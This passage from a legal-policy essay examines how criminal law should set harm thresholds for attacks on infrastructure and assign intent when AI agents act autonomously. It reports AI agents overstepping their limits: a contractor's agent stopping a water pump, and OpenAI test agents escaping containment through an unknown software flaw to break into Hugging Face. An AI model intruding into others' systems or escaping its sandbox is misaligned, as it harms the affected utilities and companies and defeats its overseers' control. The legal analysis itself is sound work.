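The Muleshoe attackers made a tank overflow, a physical effect that most hacking doesn't have. But wet ground barely counts as damage, and Hammer mentions no injury, broken equipment or loss of supply. A British prosecutor would have to argue that the attack created a significant risk of something worse. An American prosecutor could argue that it was "a threat to public health or safety", or try to show that the response cost at least $5,000. The arguments about risk have some basis, because attackers who can overfill a tank may also be able to empty it. A prosecutor would need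 an engineer to explain whether that was possible at Muleshoe, because the overflow alone doesn't prove it.

A rule that counted every physical effect would treat the attacks on Muleshoe and Natanz alike. A physical effect is therefore not enough as a threshold, and the law also has to require a minimum amount of damage or a serious danger to people.

### Deaths in Düsseldorf and London

In September 2020, ransomware disabled computers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, which had to turn away emergency patients. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with a life-threatening condition of the aorta to Wuppertal instead, about 30 kilometres away. The detour delayed her treatment by roughly an hour, and she died.

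The attackers had apparently meant to extort money from the university, not its hospital. When the police told them they had hit the hospital, they handed over the decryption key. Prosecutors in Cologne still investigated them for negligent homicide. After about two months, the prosecutors concluded that they could not establish that the attack caused the woman's death, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

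The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In a hospital, this means comparing what happened to a patient with what would have happened if treatment had come an hour earlier, which no one can observe. Causation is easier to show for a burst pipe, because sound pipes do not usually burst under ordinary conditions.

A case in London came closer to establishing a link between a cyberattack and a patient's death. On 3 June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that analyses blood for hospitals in the south-east of the city. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. In June 2025 one of them, King's College Hospital, announced that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long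 wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

Hospital investigators are looking for things to put right, so they can list a delay as a "contributing factor" if it might have mattered. To treat that delay as a cause in a criminal trial, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did matter. The British statute makes this slightly easier, because the act need not be the direct, main or only cause of the damage. If a late result and a doctor's mistake together killed a patient, the attacker could not escape liability by blaming the doctor. But the late result must still have made some difference, and on the prosecutors' findings the hour's delay in Düsseldorf made none.

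The difficulty gets worse as the number of patients grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 emergency patients in a region normally die, and that 110 die when an attack slows their treatment. The attack has killed ten people. If doctors can't tell which ten, the chance that the attack caused any given death is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and a prosecutor can't prove that it caused any particular one. The attack would then not meet a threshold that requires a proven death, even though it killed ten people.

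The statutory lists offer a way to avoid this problem. In the United States, potentially impairing one person's treatment is enough to raise the maximum sentence, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone's condition worsened. Both hospital attacks would easily qualify. In Britain, serious disruption of health services is enough for a conviction, and a significant risk to life allows a life sentence.

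The American wording is too broad for an offence that carries long prison sentences. It includes the "modification" of one person's medical examination, so moving a single skin check to another day would qualify. A better requirement would be interference with urgent care that creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury. The Düsseldorf hospital's closure to ambulances would probably meet it, whatever caused the patient's death. Proof of a death could increase the sentence but would not be needed for a conviction.

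Defendants can fairly object that this gives prosecutors an easier route to a serious conviction because the harder one is unavailable. To some extent, that is a reasonable argument against long prison sentences. However, an attacker who closes an emergency department wrongs everyone who needs it that night by endangering them, whether or not anyone dies.

### How much pollution is enough?

Legislators have set very different minimums for environmental harm, the lowest being any release at all. *R v Anglian Water Services Ltd (2003)*, a note published by the London solicitors' association LCCSA, describes a prosecution under an English law against causing sewage effluent to enter a river. A bolt had come loose on a computer-operated gate, the computer did not detect the fault, and a safety monitor was away for repair. The company pleaded guilty, and the appeal court found a £200,000 fine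 excessive.

A rule like this suits a company whose business is storing sewage and which can fairly be expected to contain it. It also avoids disputes over environmental damage, such as whether fish died. But the threshold is too low for an offence against infrastructure, because a bucketful of sewage that escaped when an agent restarted a pump would count as much as a poisoned river. The rule could also punish the utility for an intruder's actions, because the sewage belongs to the utility.

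Queensland instead graded environmental harm by severity. The 1997 text of Queensland Government's *Environmental Protection Act 1994* (1994) defined environmental harm as any adverse effect, or potential adverse effect, on an environmental value, however small or brief. Harm was "material" if it was more than trivial, or if the damage to property or the cost of prevention and restoration exceeded A$5,000. It was "serious" if that amount exceeded A$50,000, or if the harm was irreversible, widespread or of high impact. EDO's *Enforcement and Compliance under the Environmental Protection Act 1994 (Qld)* (2020) shows that Queensland still distinguished between material and serious harm two decades after Boden's attacks.

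The Maroochy incident easily qualified as serious by this measure. Some of the council's A$176,000 paid for extra security rather than environmental restoration, but the incident would have qualified even if only 29% of the total counted.

A monetary threshold is easy to apply, but it measures what people spend as well as what they have lost. A council that cleans a creek beside expensive houses will spend more than one that leaves a swamp to recover. Queensland's alternative tests partly correct for this, because damage to the swamp can still qualify if it is irreversible.

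The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024) requires member states to make it a crime to discharge substances unlawfully into air, soil or water if this causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or "substantial damage" to the environment. It lists four considerations for deciding whether damage is substantial: the condition of the place beforehand, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. Member states had to put these rules into national law by 21 May 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1203* (2024).

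The four considerations give a mixed result for Maroochy. The sewage killed marine life, which is strong evidence of damage to a living system. But the clean-up took days, the polluted drain was only hundreds of metres long, and neither account of the spill describes permanent effects. The urban drain was also probably not pristine before the spill, although the creek and canal may have been in better condition. A court would probably find substantial damage, mainly because of the dead animals, but a good defence lawyer could contest that finding on several grounds.

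The directive also has a higher grade of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least eight years. It applies only if the damage is widespread and substantial, and either irreversible or long-lasting. The damage at Maroochy was probably too limited in extent and duration to qualify.

The law of war sets the highest threshold. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. All three conditions must be met. The protocol does not define them, but its negotiators generally understood "long-term" to mean decades.

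| Threshold | Applied to the Maroochy spill |
|---|---|
| Any release | Met as soon as sewage entered the drain |
| Queensland's "serious" harm | Met: the jury convicted Boden |
| EU "substantial damage" | Probably met, but open to argument |
| EU higher grade | Probably not met |
| Law of war | Not met |

A much bigger spill would also fail the last test. If an agent had taken over all of Maroochy's pumping stations and released a full day's sewage, the volume would have been nearly 44 times larger. That might have been disastrous for swimmers, fishermen and wildlife, but sewage mostly breaks down within weeks or months, so damage lasting decades would be very hard to show. In practice, a threshold borrowed from the law of war would exclude all sewage spills and cover only attacks that released persistent poisons or radioactive material.

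The bar is this high for armies because they damage the environment almost whenever they fight. A peacetime saboteur has no comparable excuse, and neither does a company whose AI agent got into a treatment plant's systems by accident, although the company's fault is of a different kind.

"Substantial damage" therefore seems the best of these thresholds for a criminal offence, provided that the statute includes the four considerations and covers likely as well as actual damage. A duty to report incidents can start at any release, because a utility can notice sewage in a drain long before biologists have assessed the harm to fish.

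The European wording would still need an addition to cover attacks that an agent repeats. If 100 pumping stations each spill a little into a different stream, the damage to any one stream might not be substantial. Queensland added up separate amounts of property damage, and section 3ZA treats a series of acts as one. A drafter could combine these ideas by adding up all the damage that results from each decision to launch an agent, as with the risk.

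## Measuring service disruption in power, water, ports and healthcare

A law that counted only physical and environmental harm would not cover the nine hours that 3,000 homes spent without water after the contractor's agent stopped the pump. Losing a service can kill people even when the equipment survives. The blackout of August 2003, which was not caused by an attack, left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power but did little damage to the grid. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. As with the hospital attacks, it would be hard to prove that the blackout killed any particular person.

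That is a good reason to treat service disruption as a harm in its own right. But disruption can range from ten minutes without power to a month without water, so a legislature also needs a way to measure it.

### Customer-hours and what they leave out

Electricity companies usually start by measuring disruption in customer-hours, the number of customers who lost service multiplied by the hours they went without it. The contractor's agent caused 27,000 customer-hours of disruption. Customer-hours are easy to add up across many places, so they are useful for measuring the total disruption when an agent repeats an attack. If the agent stopped 100 similar booster stations, the total would be 2.7 million customer-hours.

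However, very different outages can have the same total. An outage of 27,000 customer-hours could mean that 27,000 homes had no water for an hour, or that 40 homes had none for four weeks. Most of the first group would barely notice, while some of the second would have to move out. A fair measure therefore needs more detail:

- People affected: a hospital or a block of flats may be a single customer.
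- Duration: harm often jumps at a particular moment, such as when a generator runs out of fuel.
- How essential the service is: a patient on a ventilator needs electricity more than an office does.
- Substitutes: bottled water, a second port or a nearby hospital can reduce the harm.
- Time to restore: the service may return long before the equipment behind it works normally.

There is no settled formula for combining these. Some experts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* think even the electricity industry, where companies have counted outages for decades, lacks agreed measures of resilience.

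### Ukraine's grid, December 2015

On 23 December 2015 hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, all within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers, who operated the breakers themselves. Field staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that all service returned within three to six hours.

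The attack therefore caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of disruption, and about half that if everyone had power again after three hours. It is hard to be more precise because the sources conflict. NDTV reports a six-hour outage for some 80,000 customers of one company, Prykarpattyaoblenergo. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) links the same number to another, Kyivoblenergo, which reported that its substations were disconnected for three hours. (E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats.) The attackers also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. A small utility that relies on such calls to find out who has lost power might never get an accurate count.

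SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's consumers. They thought the power companies would probably rate it high or critical. Both ratings are reasonable, but a statute has to choose between them. If it measured disruption as a share of the national population, the loss of a village's entire water supply would never count.

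Customer-hours also stop accumulating when power is restored. When US officials published their account in February 2016, two months after the attack, all three companies were still operating under constraints. Their customers had electricity, but the companies would have been less able to respond to a storm or a second attack. A court should be able to consider this reduced capacity when judging how serious an attack was, but counting those two months as a blackout would be misleading.

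SANS warned that companies more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The same attack could cause a much longer outage at such a company. Developers therefore have good reason to test for worse outcomes than Ukraine's, but a court judging a completed attack should use the outage that occurred.

A more recent blackout, in Caracas on 3 January 2026, is less useful for measuring what hackers can do. President Trump attributed it to "a certain expertise", but *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders do not know what US Cyber Command contributed. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm in conflicts, lists an alleged American strike that physically damaged several substations in the city, so the hours that people spent without power may have had little to do with hacking.

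### Water that runs and water that people can drink

In September 2024 Arkansas City, a Kansas town of about 12,000 people, switched its water treatment plant to manual operation after a cyberattack. The city reported no interruption to the supply, so the attack caused no customer-hours of disruption, a measure that doesn't count the strain on staff. The attack on Minot in 2026 had the same result.

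In December 2023, hackers attacked the pumping system of a small private water scheme in Erris, in the west of Ireland, leaving about 180 homes without water for two days. That is roughly 8,600 customer-hours, less than 1% of the maximum for Ukraine, although each household's outage lasted at least eight times as long. The Erris attack would count as trivial under a threshold based only on total customer-hours.

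If an AI agent stops a water pump at 2 a.m. and the town's tank holds four hours' supply, nobody loses water until 6 a.m. Measurement of the disruption should start when the taps run dry, because staff can still prevent an outage until then. This way, a faster response correctly reduces the measured harm.

A boil-water notice is a partial loss of service, because people can still flush their toilets but can't safely drink tap water without boiling it. A legislature could treat drinking water and water for washing as separate services, so that a notice would count as a disruption to only one of them. Bottled water is a decent substitute for drinking, at least for a few days, but it can't supply fire hydrants or a dialysis clinic, where one session can use more than 100 litres of treated water.

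### Containers in Nagoya and at Maersk

On 4 July 2023 ransomware disabled the software that manages containers at Nagoya, Japan's busiest port by tonnage. The cranes were intact, but without the software the terminals could not track where each container went. They began to reopen about two and a half days later. Japan's transport ministry counted 37 delayed ships and about 20,000 affected containers.

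Customer-hours make little sense for a port, whose direct customers are shipping lines and haulage companies. Counting delayed containers is better, but it gives a container of garden chairs the same weight as one of medicine. Most cargo can wait, since it already spends days or weeks at sea and many importers keep some stock in case a ship is late. A car factory that keeps only a few hours' supply of parts is more vulnerable to delays, as is an island with one port.

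The Danish shipping company Maersk shows how much the choice of measure matters. In June 2017 malware called NotPetya, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread to the company's computers around the world. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, writes that NotPetya brought Maersk to a halt for a week and caused more than $10 billion of damage. That figure is an estimate of the damage worldwide, while Maersk put its own loss at up to $300 million.

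The week-long halt is doubtful. Maersk's chairman later said that the company rebuilt its computer systems in ten days and that staff working by hand limited the fall in volume to about 20%. If that fall lasted all ten days, Maersk lost the equivalent of two days' shipping. The chairman had a reason to praise his staff, and conditions at the worst-hit terminals were much worse than the average. Even so, the amount of cargo that did not move would be a more informative measure than the number of days of disruption.

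### Appointments, ambulances and insurance claims

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Auditors found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that ran hospitals and other services in England, as well as nearly 600 family doctors' practices. Health officials estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care.

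The number of cancelled appointments is a natural measure of disruption, but it doesn't show how urgent the appointments were. Of the 6,912 cancellations that officials individually identified after WannaCry, at least 139, or 2%, were for patients whom a doctor had urgently referred because they might have cancer. Cancelling thousands of hearing tests could be less dangerous than closing an emergency department for an afternoon. Saira Ghafur and colleagues at Imperial College London later found no significant rise in deaths at the affected hospitals, although hospital death rates would not reveal every patient whose condition got worse because of a delay.

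The disruption from the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare is harder to measure. The American company passes insurance claims and approvals between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. When the attack shut down its systems, hospitals' own equipment still worked, but some hospitals could not get an insurer's approval for treatment, and many did not receive money they were owed. Some of the company's services were down for months.

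In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. Hospitals were asking the government for financial help at the time, so they had some reason to emphasise the harm, but the effect was clearly widespread, though uneven. If a court multiplied the number of patients at those hospitals by the weeks of disruption, the figure would be enormous, even though most of those patients received their treatment. For both attacks, the best measure is the amount of urgent care that people missed or received dangerously late. Lost payments could count separately as an economic loss.

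### Why one number cannot serve all four

A single duration threshold would not suit both ports and hospitals. An hour's delay at a container port would be hard to distinguish from ordinary congestion, but an hour without power in an intensive care unit could kill several patients if the backup generator failed. A threshold short enough to protect those patients would also count routine port delays as attacks on infrastructure. A three-day threshold would exclude the attack on the port of Nagoya and would be far too long for a hospital.

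| Service | Likely effect of losing it for an hour | What can reduce the harm | A suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Inconvenience for most people, danger for some at home on medical equipment | Batteries and generators | People without power, and for how long |
| Water | Often none while a tank lasts | Tanks, bottled water, deliveries by lorry | People without safe water, and for how long |
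| Container port | A longer queue | Other ports and existing stocks | Share of normal cargo that did not move |
| Intensive care | Possible deaths | Backup power, manual equipment, other hospitals | Urgent treatment missed or dangerously delayed |

A legislature could combine these measures into a single score by giving each service a weight. The score would allow comparison across sectors and give one total for an agent that disrupted both a hospital and a port. But someone would have to decide whether an hour of lost intensive care equals a hundred delayed containers or ten thousand. Either answer would be a guess that could determine whether a defendant goes to prison.

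It seems better to set a separate limit for each sector and allow more than one way of reaching it. For water, as an illustration, the law might apply when 5,000 people have no safe supply for six hours, 1,000 have none for a day or 100 have none for two days. These limits would cover the contractor's outage and the one in Erris, assuming two or three people in each home, but not the attack in Arkansas City, where nobody lost water. Longer outages would qualify with far fewer people affected because households run out of substitutes.

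A fixed six-hour limit would exclude an outage of five hours and fifty minutes, which is hardly less serious than one of six hours. Attackers can also aim just below a known limit, although they would have difficulty controlling how quickly a utility recovers. A drafter could add a general clause for any other disruption that seriously endangers people and leave a jury to apply it to the facts. That clause would be particularly useful for hospitals, where a disruption may affect few people.

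### When operators already have to report

Regulators have set limits like these for years, mainly to decide when an operator must report an incident. The US Energy Department's emergency form, DOE-417, sets some of the clearest limits. An electricity company must report when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more, or when it has an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts is roughly the demand of 250,000 homes. The megawatt limit covers strain on the grid even if the lost demand came from a few large factories.

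A long outage can still fall below the customer limit. If 49,000 customers lost power for two weeks, the outage would total about 16.5 million customer-hours, 12 times the maximum for Ukraine, but would not meet the limit. The department avoids this problem for cyberattacks by also requiring a report of any attack that interrupts the operation of the electrical system, whatever the size of the outage. This is sensible because a small attack on one company may be the first of many.

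The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators to report any "significant" incident, meaning one that has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. Because "could cause" is included, the definition also covers an attack that staff stopped in time, as at Aliquippa. The directive doesn't specify a number of customers or hours for a waterworks or hospital. A later regulation sets figures for some digital businesses. For example, a cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

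The wider American rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is still unfinished. CISA missed its September target for the rule and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

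Under CISA's 2024 proposal, organisations would have to report "substantial" incidents, including those that significantly disrupt operations or seriously affect safety. The proposal sets no general minimum for the number of people affected or the hours of disruption. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The final rule may change both the definition and the organisations it covers.

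Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes companies' objection that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. The concern is plausible, since CISA would receive about 87 reports a day if each organisation filed one every ten years. Yet the proposal would also miss some real outages. It generally covered water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so it would probably exclude Braham, the small Minnesota town whose treatment plant shut down in July.

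| Rule | Size of disruption required | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department form | 50,000 customers for an hour, or 300 megawatts for 15 minutes | Six hours for the customer limit, one hour for the megawatt limit |
| Same form, for a cyberattack | Any interruption of electrical operations | One hour |
| NIS2 | Severe operational disruption, or the potential for it; no general figure | 24 hours |
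| CIRCIA, as proposed | "Substantial" incident; no general figure | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious and irreversible disruption"; no figure | Two days |

None of these thresholds should be copied unchanged into a criminal code. "Significant" and "substantial" are too vague, and the American form's minimum number of customers would exclude a village that loses power for a week.

### Is an outage repaired in a day irreversible?

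The EU AI Act covers both the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the utilities that use them, but the duty to report serious incidents falls mainly on the providers. The act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction of an AI system that leads, even indirectly, to "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". This is a demanding test because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible.

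Ukraine's blackout ended within six hours, so on an ordinary reading it was reversible. Johansmeyer (2025), who compared several blackouts, observes that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. If every disruption that ends counts as reversible, the clause would exclude nearly all the outages described above, including Nagoya's, and might apply only when a plant never reopened.

Counting the lost hours as "irreversible" would leave the word with no effect, because the hours lost in any outage cannot be recovered. The word also cannot refer mainly to deaths, because the act separately lists death and serious harm to health, along with serious harm to property or the environment.

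A more promising reading is based on the equipment. The attackers in Ukraine damaged some communication devices at substations beyond recovery. Staff restored the electricity, but the companies still could not control those substations remotely. Since the act refers to the "management or operation" of infrastructure and not just to supply, a court could treat that loss as irreversible until the companies had replaced the devices. The weakness in this argument is that replacing the devices also reverses the loss, only more slowly and at greater expense.

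This reading is still preferable because it gives the clause an effect. The deadline is another reason not to require permanent loss, since a provider generally has two days to report such an incident, and a utility may not know by then whether its equipment will ever work again. European legislators could solve the problem by replacing "and" with "or", or by basing the test on how long and how difficult the repair is likely to be. Until they do, a company whose AI system blacked out a city for a day, without seriously hurting anyone or damaging property, could plausibly argue that it did not need to report the incident under this definition.

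### How big is a $100 billion blackout?

AI developers and governments also describe disasters by their financial cost. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines an AI-enabled cyberattack that causes $100 billion of economic damage. It estimates how large a blackout would have to be to cause that much damage, then considers two ways attackers might cause one. They could damage important equipment, or start a blackout that spreads and then prevent operators from ending it.

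An estimated 100 million people would have to lose power for about a week. GovAI puts this at about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

In a week-long outage, 100 million people would lose 16.8 billion person-hours of electricity (168 hours each). That is about 12,400 times the upper limit of 1.35 million customer-hours for the attack in Ukraine. However, one customer account usually serves a whole household. If each Ukrainian account represented 2.5 people, the attack caused up to 3.4 million person-hours of disruption, and the ratio falls to about 5,000. The gap is still so large that the exact household size hardly affects the comparison.

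Dividing the damage by the person-hours gives about $6 for each hour a person spends without power. This is an average for one imagined disaster and would not apply everywhere. A blackout in a financial district on a Monday costs more than one in a suburb on a Sunday night, and losses grow faster once factories run out of stock.

In a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., and deaths rose as health and safety systems failed. Fortune (2015) notes that Lloyd's considered such an attack technologically possible but not necessarily likely. Insurance Journal reports possible losses of up to a trillion dollars. This is ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people, partly because Lloyd's worst case lasts longer and includes several years of economic effects. Whether an attack meets a dollar threshold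 can therefore depend on the economist's assumptions, even when a similar number of people lose power.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle that would prevent attackers from causing a $100 billion blackout. The main constraint is organisational, because attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. For comparison, Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations in 2015, while the American grid has 55,000 substations and 3,300 utilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

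GovAI concludes that developers should not use the $100 billion blackout scenario to decide when to introduce costly safeguards specific to it. An AI system that let relatively unskilled people cause such a blackout would probably create worse dangers in other fields first. The most capable states may already be able to cause one, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside a war, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk they pose. An attack causing $10 billion of damage looks qualitatively easier to carry out and may be a better trigger for safeguards.

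This is a strong argument against waiting for evidence of the largest disaster, but it is less reassuring about whether one could happen, because copies of an AI agent might relieve the shortage that GovAI identifies. A group with the skill to attack one substation but too few people to attack a hundred could assign each target to a different copy. The copies would still need accurate knowledge of each site, and operators would be trying to restore power at the same time.

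At the same $6 an hour, a $10 billion blackout would mean 10 million people without power for a week, about 500 times the disruption in Ukraine. Reaching even the $1 billion floor in California's SB 53 would take 7 million people without power for a day, and a court would have to count lost income as property damage. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a developer would learn more by testing how many separate utilities its agents can disrupt at once than by trying to predict the total cost. A system that can disrupt three at once is already a danger to the people those utilities serve, and a developer could detect the growth from three to thirty long before anyone could demonstrate a $10 billion attack.

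## Intent, causation and who is responsible

Once a legislature has decided how much disruption meets the threshold, it must still decide who is responsible for it. American hacking law depends on a person's intent, which may be missing when an AI agent acts unsupervised. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may need to act. How much Congress would have to change the law depends on which mental states the law now requires and which act each one applies to.

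### Three ways to damage a computer

The damage provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), contains three offences. All three concern "protected" computers, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.

| Offence | What the person does | Mental state for getting in | Mental state for the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly causes the sending of a program, code or command | None required | Intent |
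| (B) | Accesses a computer without authorisation | Intent | Recklessness |
| (C) | Accesses a computer without authorisation | Intent | None, but the victim must also suffer a loss |

A saboteur who tells an AI agent to stop a pump commits the offence in (A). A spy who breaks into a waterworks' network to copy documents, and freezes a controller while scanning it, commits the offence in (B) if he knew the scan might do this. If the danger never occurred to him, he commits the offence in (C), which carries at most a year in prison for a first offence.

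The contractor who slept while his agent stopped the pump fits none of these. He launched a program but did not intend any damage, so (A) does not apply. He was reckless, but under (B) recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must be intentional, and he never intended to access the waterworks. A prosecutor could not rely on the separate offence of obtaining information either, because it also requires intentional access.

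*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. That would be hard to prove against the contractor, who did not know at 2 a.m. that his agent had found a controller.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American law firm, suggests a possible way around this. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he deliberately avoided confirming it, but the Supreme Court requires him to have believed that the fact was highly probable. A contractor who switched off his logs because he suspected that the agent broke into other companies every night might count as wilfully blind, but one who thought there was a 5% chance that it would break into another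 company would not.

### The Morris worm

The usual precedent for a program that did more than its programmer planned is *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 federal appeals court decision. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. He wanted it to spread quietly, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy. He expected some administrators to block the program by setting their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the program would check, and many machines filled up with copies and crashed.

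Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he had intended the damage as well as the access. The court disagreed, holding that "intentionally" in the statute as it then stood applied only to the access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but subparagraph (C) similarly requires intent for the access and not for the damage.

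Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* in support of liability for the AI incidents of July 2026. The case is a good answer to a defendant who argues that the damage exceeded his plan, because Morris wrote his program to get into computers he had no permission to use and then lost control of how many copies it made. It is a much weaker answer to a defendant who never planned an intrusion, such as OpenAI, which lost control of whether there would be one at all.

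The other precedent has the same limitation. In a 2021 civil case against Porsche, a court accepted that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage, but Porsche had sent the update deliberately.

### Was the Hugging Face test reckless?

The case for recklessness is that OpenAI ran highly capable models, set them to exploit software flaws, deliberately reduced their safeguards and left them a limited connection to the outside. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* gives the main reply, which is that removing safeguards is the industry's standard way to measure what a model can do, much as engineers might remove the brakes for a crash test. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and had tried to contain them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly points out that companies do not generally offer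 these models to customers under such test conditions.

The reply is persuasive about the safeguards, because a developer learns little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses to, and the public is safer if the developer finds out before release. It is less persuasive about containment. The only link between OpenAI's test environment and the outside was third-party software, and the agents escaped through an unknown flaw in it. A company testing whether models can find unknown flaws has a particular reason not to let containment depend on one program having no such flaws. AND Magazine's *AI keeps crossing lines* adds that OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July, six days after it ended. That looks careless, but it does not prove that anybody knew of a substantial risk and disregarded it.

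The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he explains recklessness as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is closer to what criminal lawyers usually call knowledge. Under the ordinary definition of recklessness, awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk is enough. This makes the case against OpenAI look somewhat stronger than Calo suggests, but it is still doubtful because no such escape had been publicly known before.

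Even if a jury found recklessness, (B) would still require proof of intentional access. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not use the current statute to bring charges over these hacks. TechCrunch, quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), wrote that prosecutors might have had an easier case if the agents had hit critical infrastructure. A disabled pump would certainly make the damage easier to prove and prosecutors more willing to bring charges, but it would not show that anyone intended to gain access.

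After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and Google made similar ones. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. She is right that ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each disclosure, which helps to prove recklessness or negligence. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from intending, or even expecting, that a particular agent will break into a particular company.

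### What prosecutors intend to pursue

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. Its examples include "employing AI agents" to take data that somebody then uses for an unlawful purpose. Alston & Bird point out that the order does not widen the statute. Forkast's *Who is the defendant when an AI agent acts autonomously* criticises the order for treating agents simply as tools that people use. That description suits the ARTEX users but fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because nobody there had employed the agents to take anything from Hugging Face.

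FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should spend its resources on people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* He did not think it right to punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal then altered.

Patel was describing priorities, which a later director can change and which would not bind a court. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the department already has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly and causes substantial damage. Attorney General Todd Blanche has promised to investigate anyone connected with AI who breaks the criminal law. Still, a utility should not count on the FBI to treat a careless contractor as an urgent case.

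### If the agent were an employee

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Congress could extend that rule to AI agents, so that an agent's aim would count as the company's intent. Above the Law cites the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that courts should judge an actor's intent by how it functions, not by what it experiences. On that view, the agents plainly intended to get into Hugging Face.

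In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose browser includes an agent that shops for users. According to Techdirt, the court held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". In that case, users had told the agent to visit Amazon. If courts apply the same reasoning to an agent that picked its own target, a prosecutor may find no person who intentionally accessed anything.

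An employer that trained its staff well can still be guilty of an employee's crime, but the employee had a guilty mind for a court to examine. If the law treats an AI agent like an employee, a company could be guilty of an intentional crime even though every human involved took all reasonable precautions. That may be tolerable when the company only has to pay damages, but it is hard to justify for a criminal conviction.

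A better law would describe what the people did wrong. Congress could create an offence of knowingly launching a program while recklessly disregarding a substantial risk that it will interfere with someone else's computer and cause a listed harm. The contractor would be guilty if his agent's two earlier intrusions made him aware of such a risk, but a tester who had contained the agent properly would not be. Because the offence would cover a simple worm as well as an AI agent, it would also answer Bailey's concern that hacking laws are supposed to be technology neutral.

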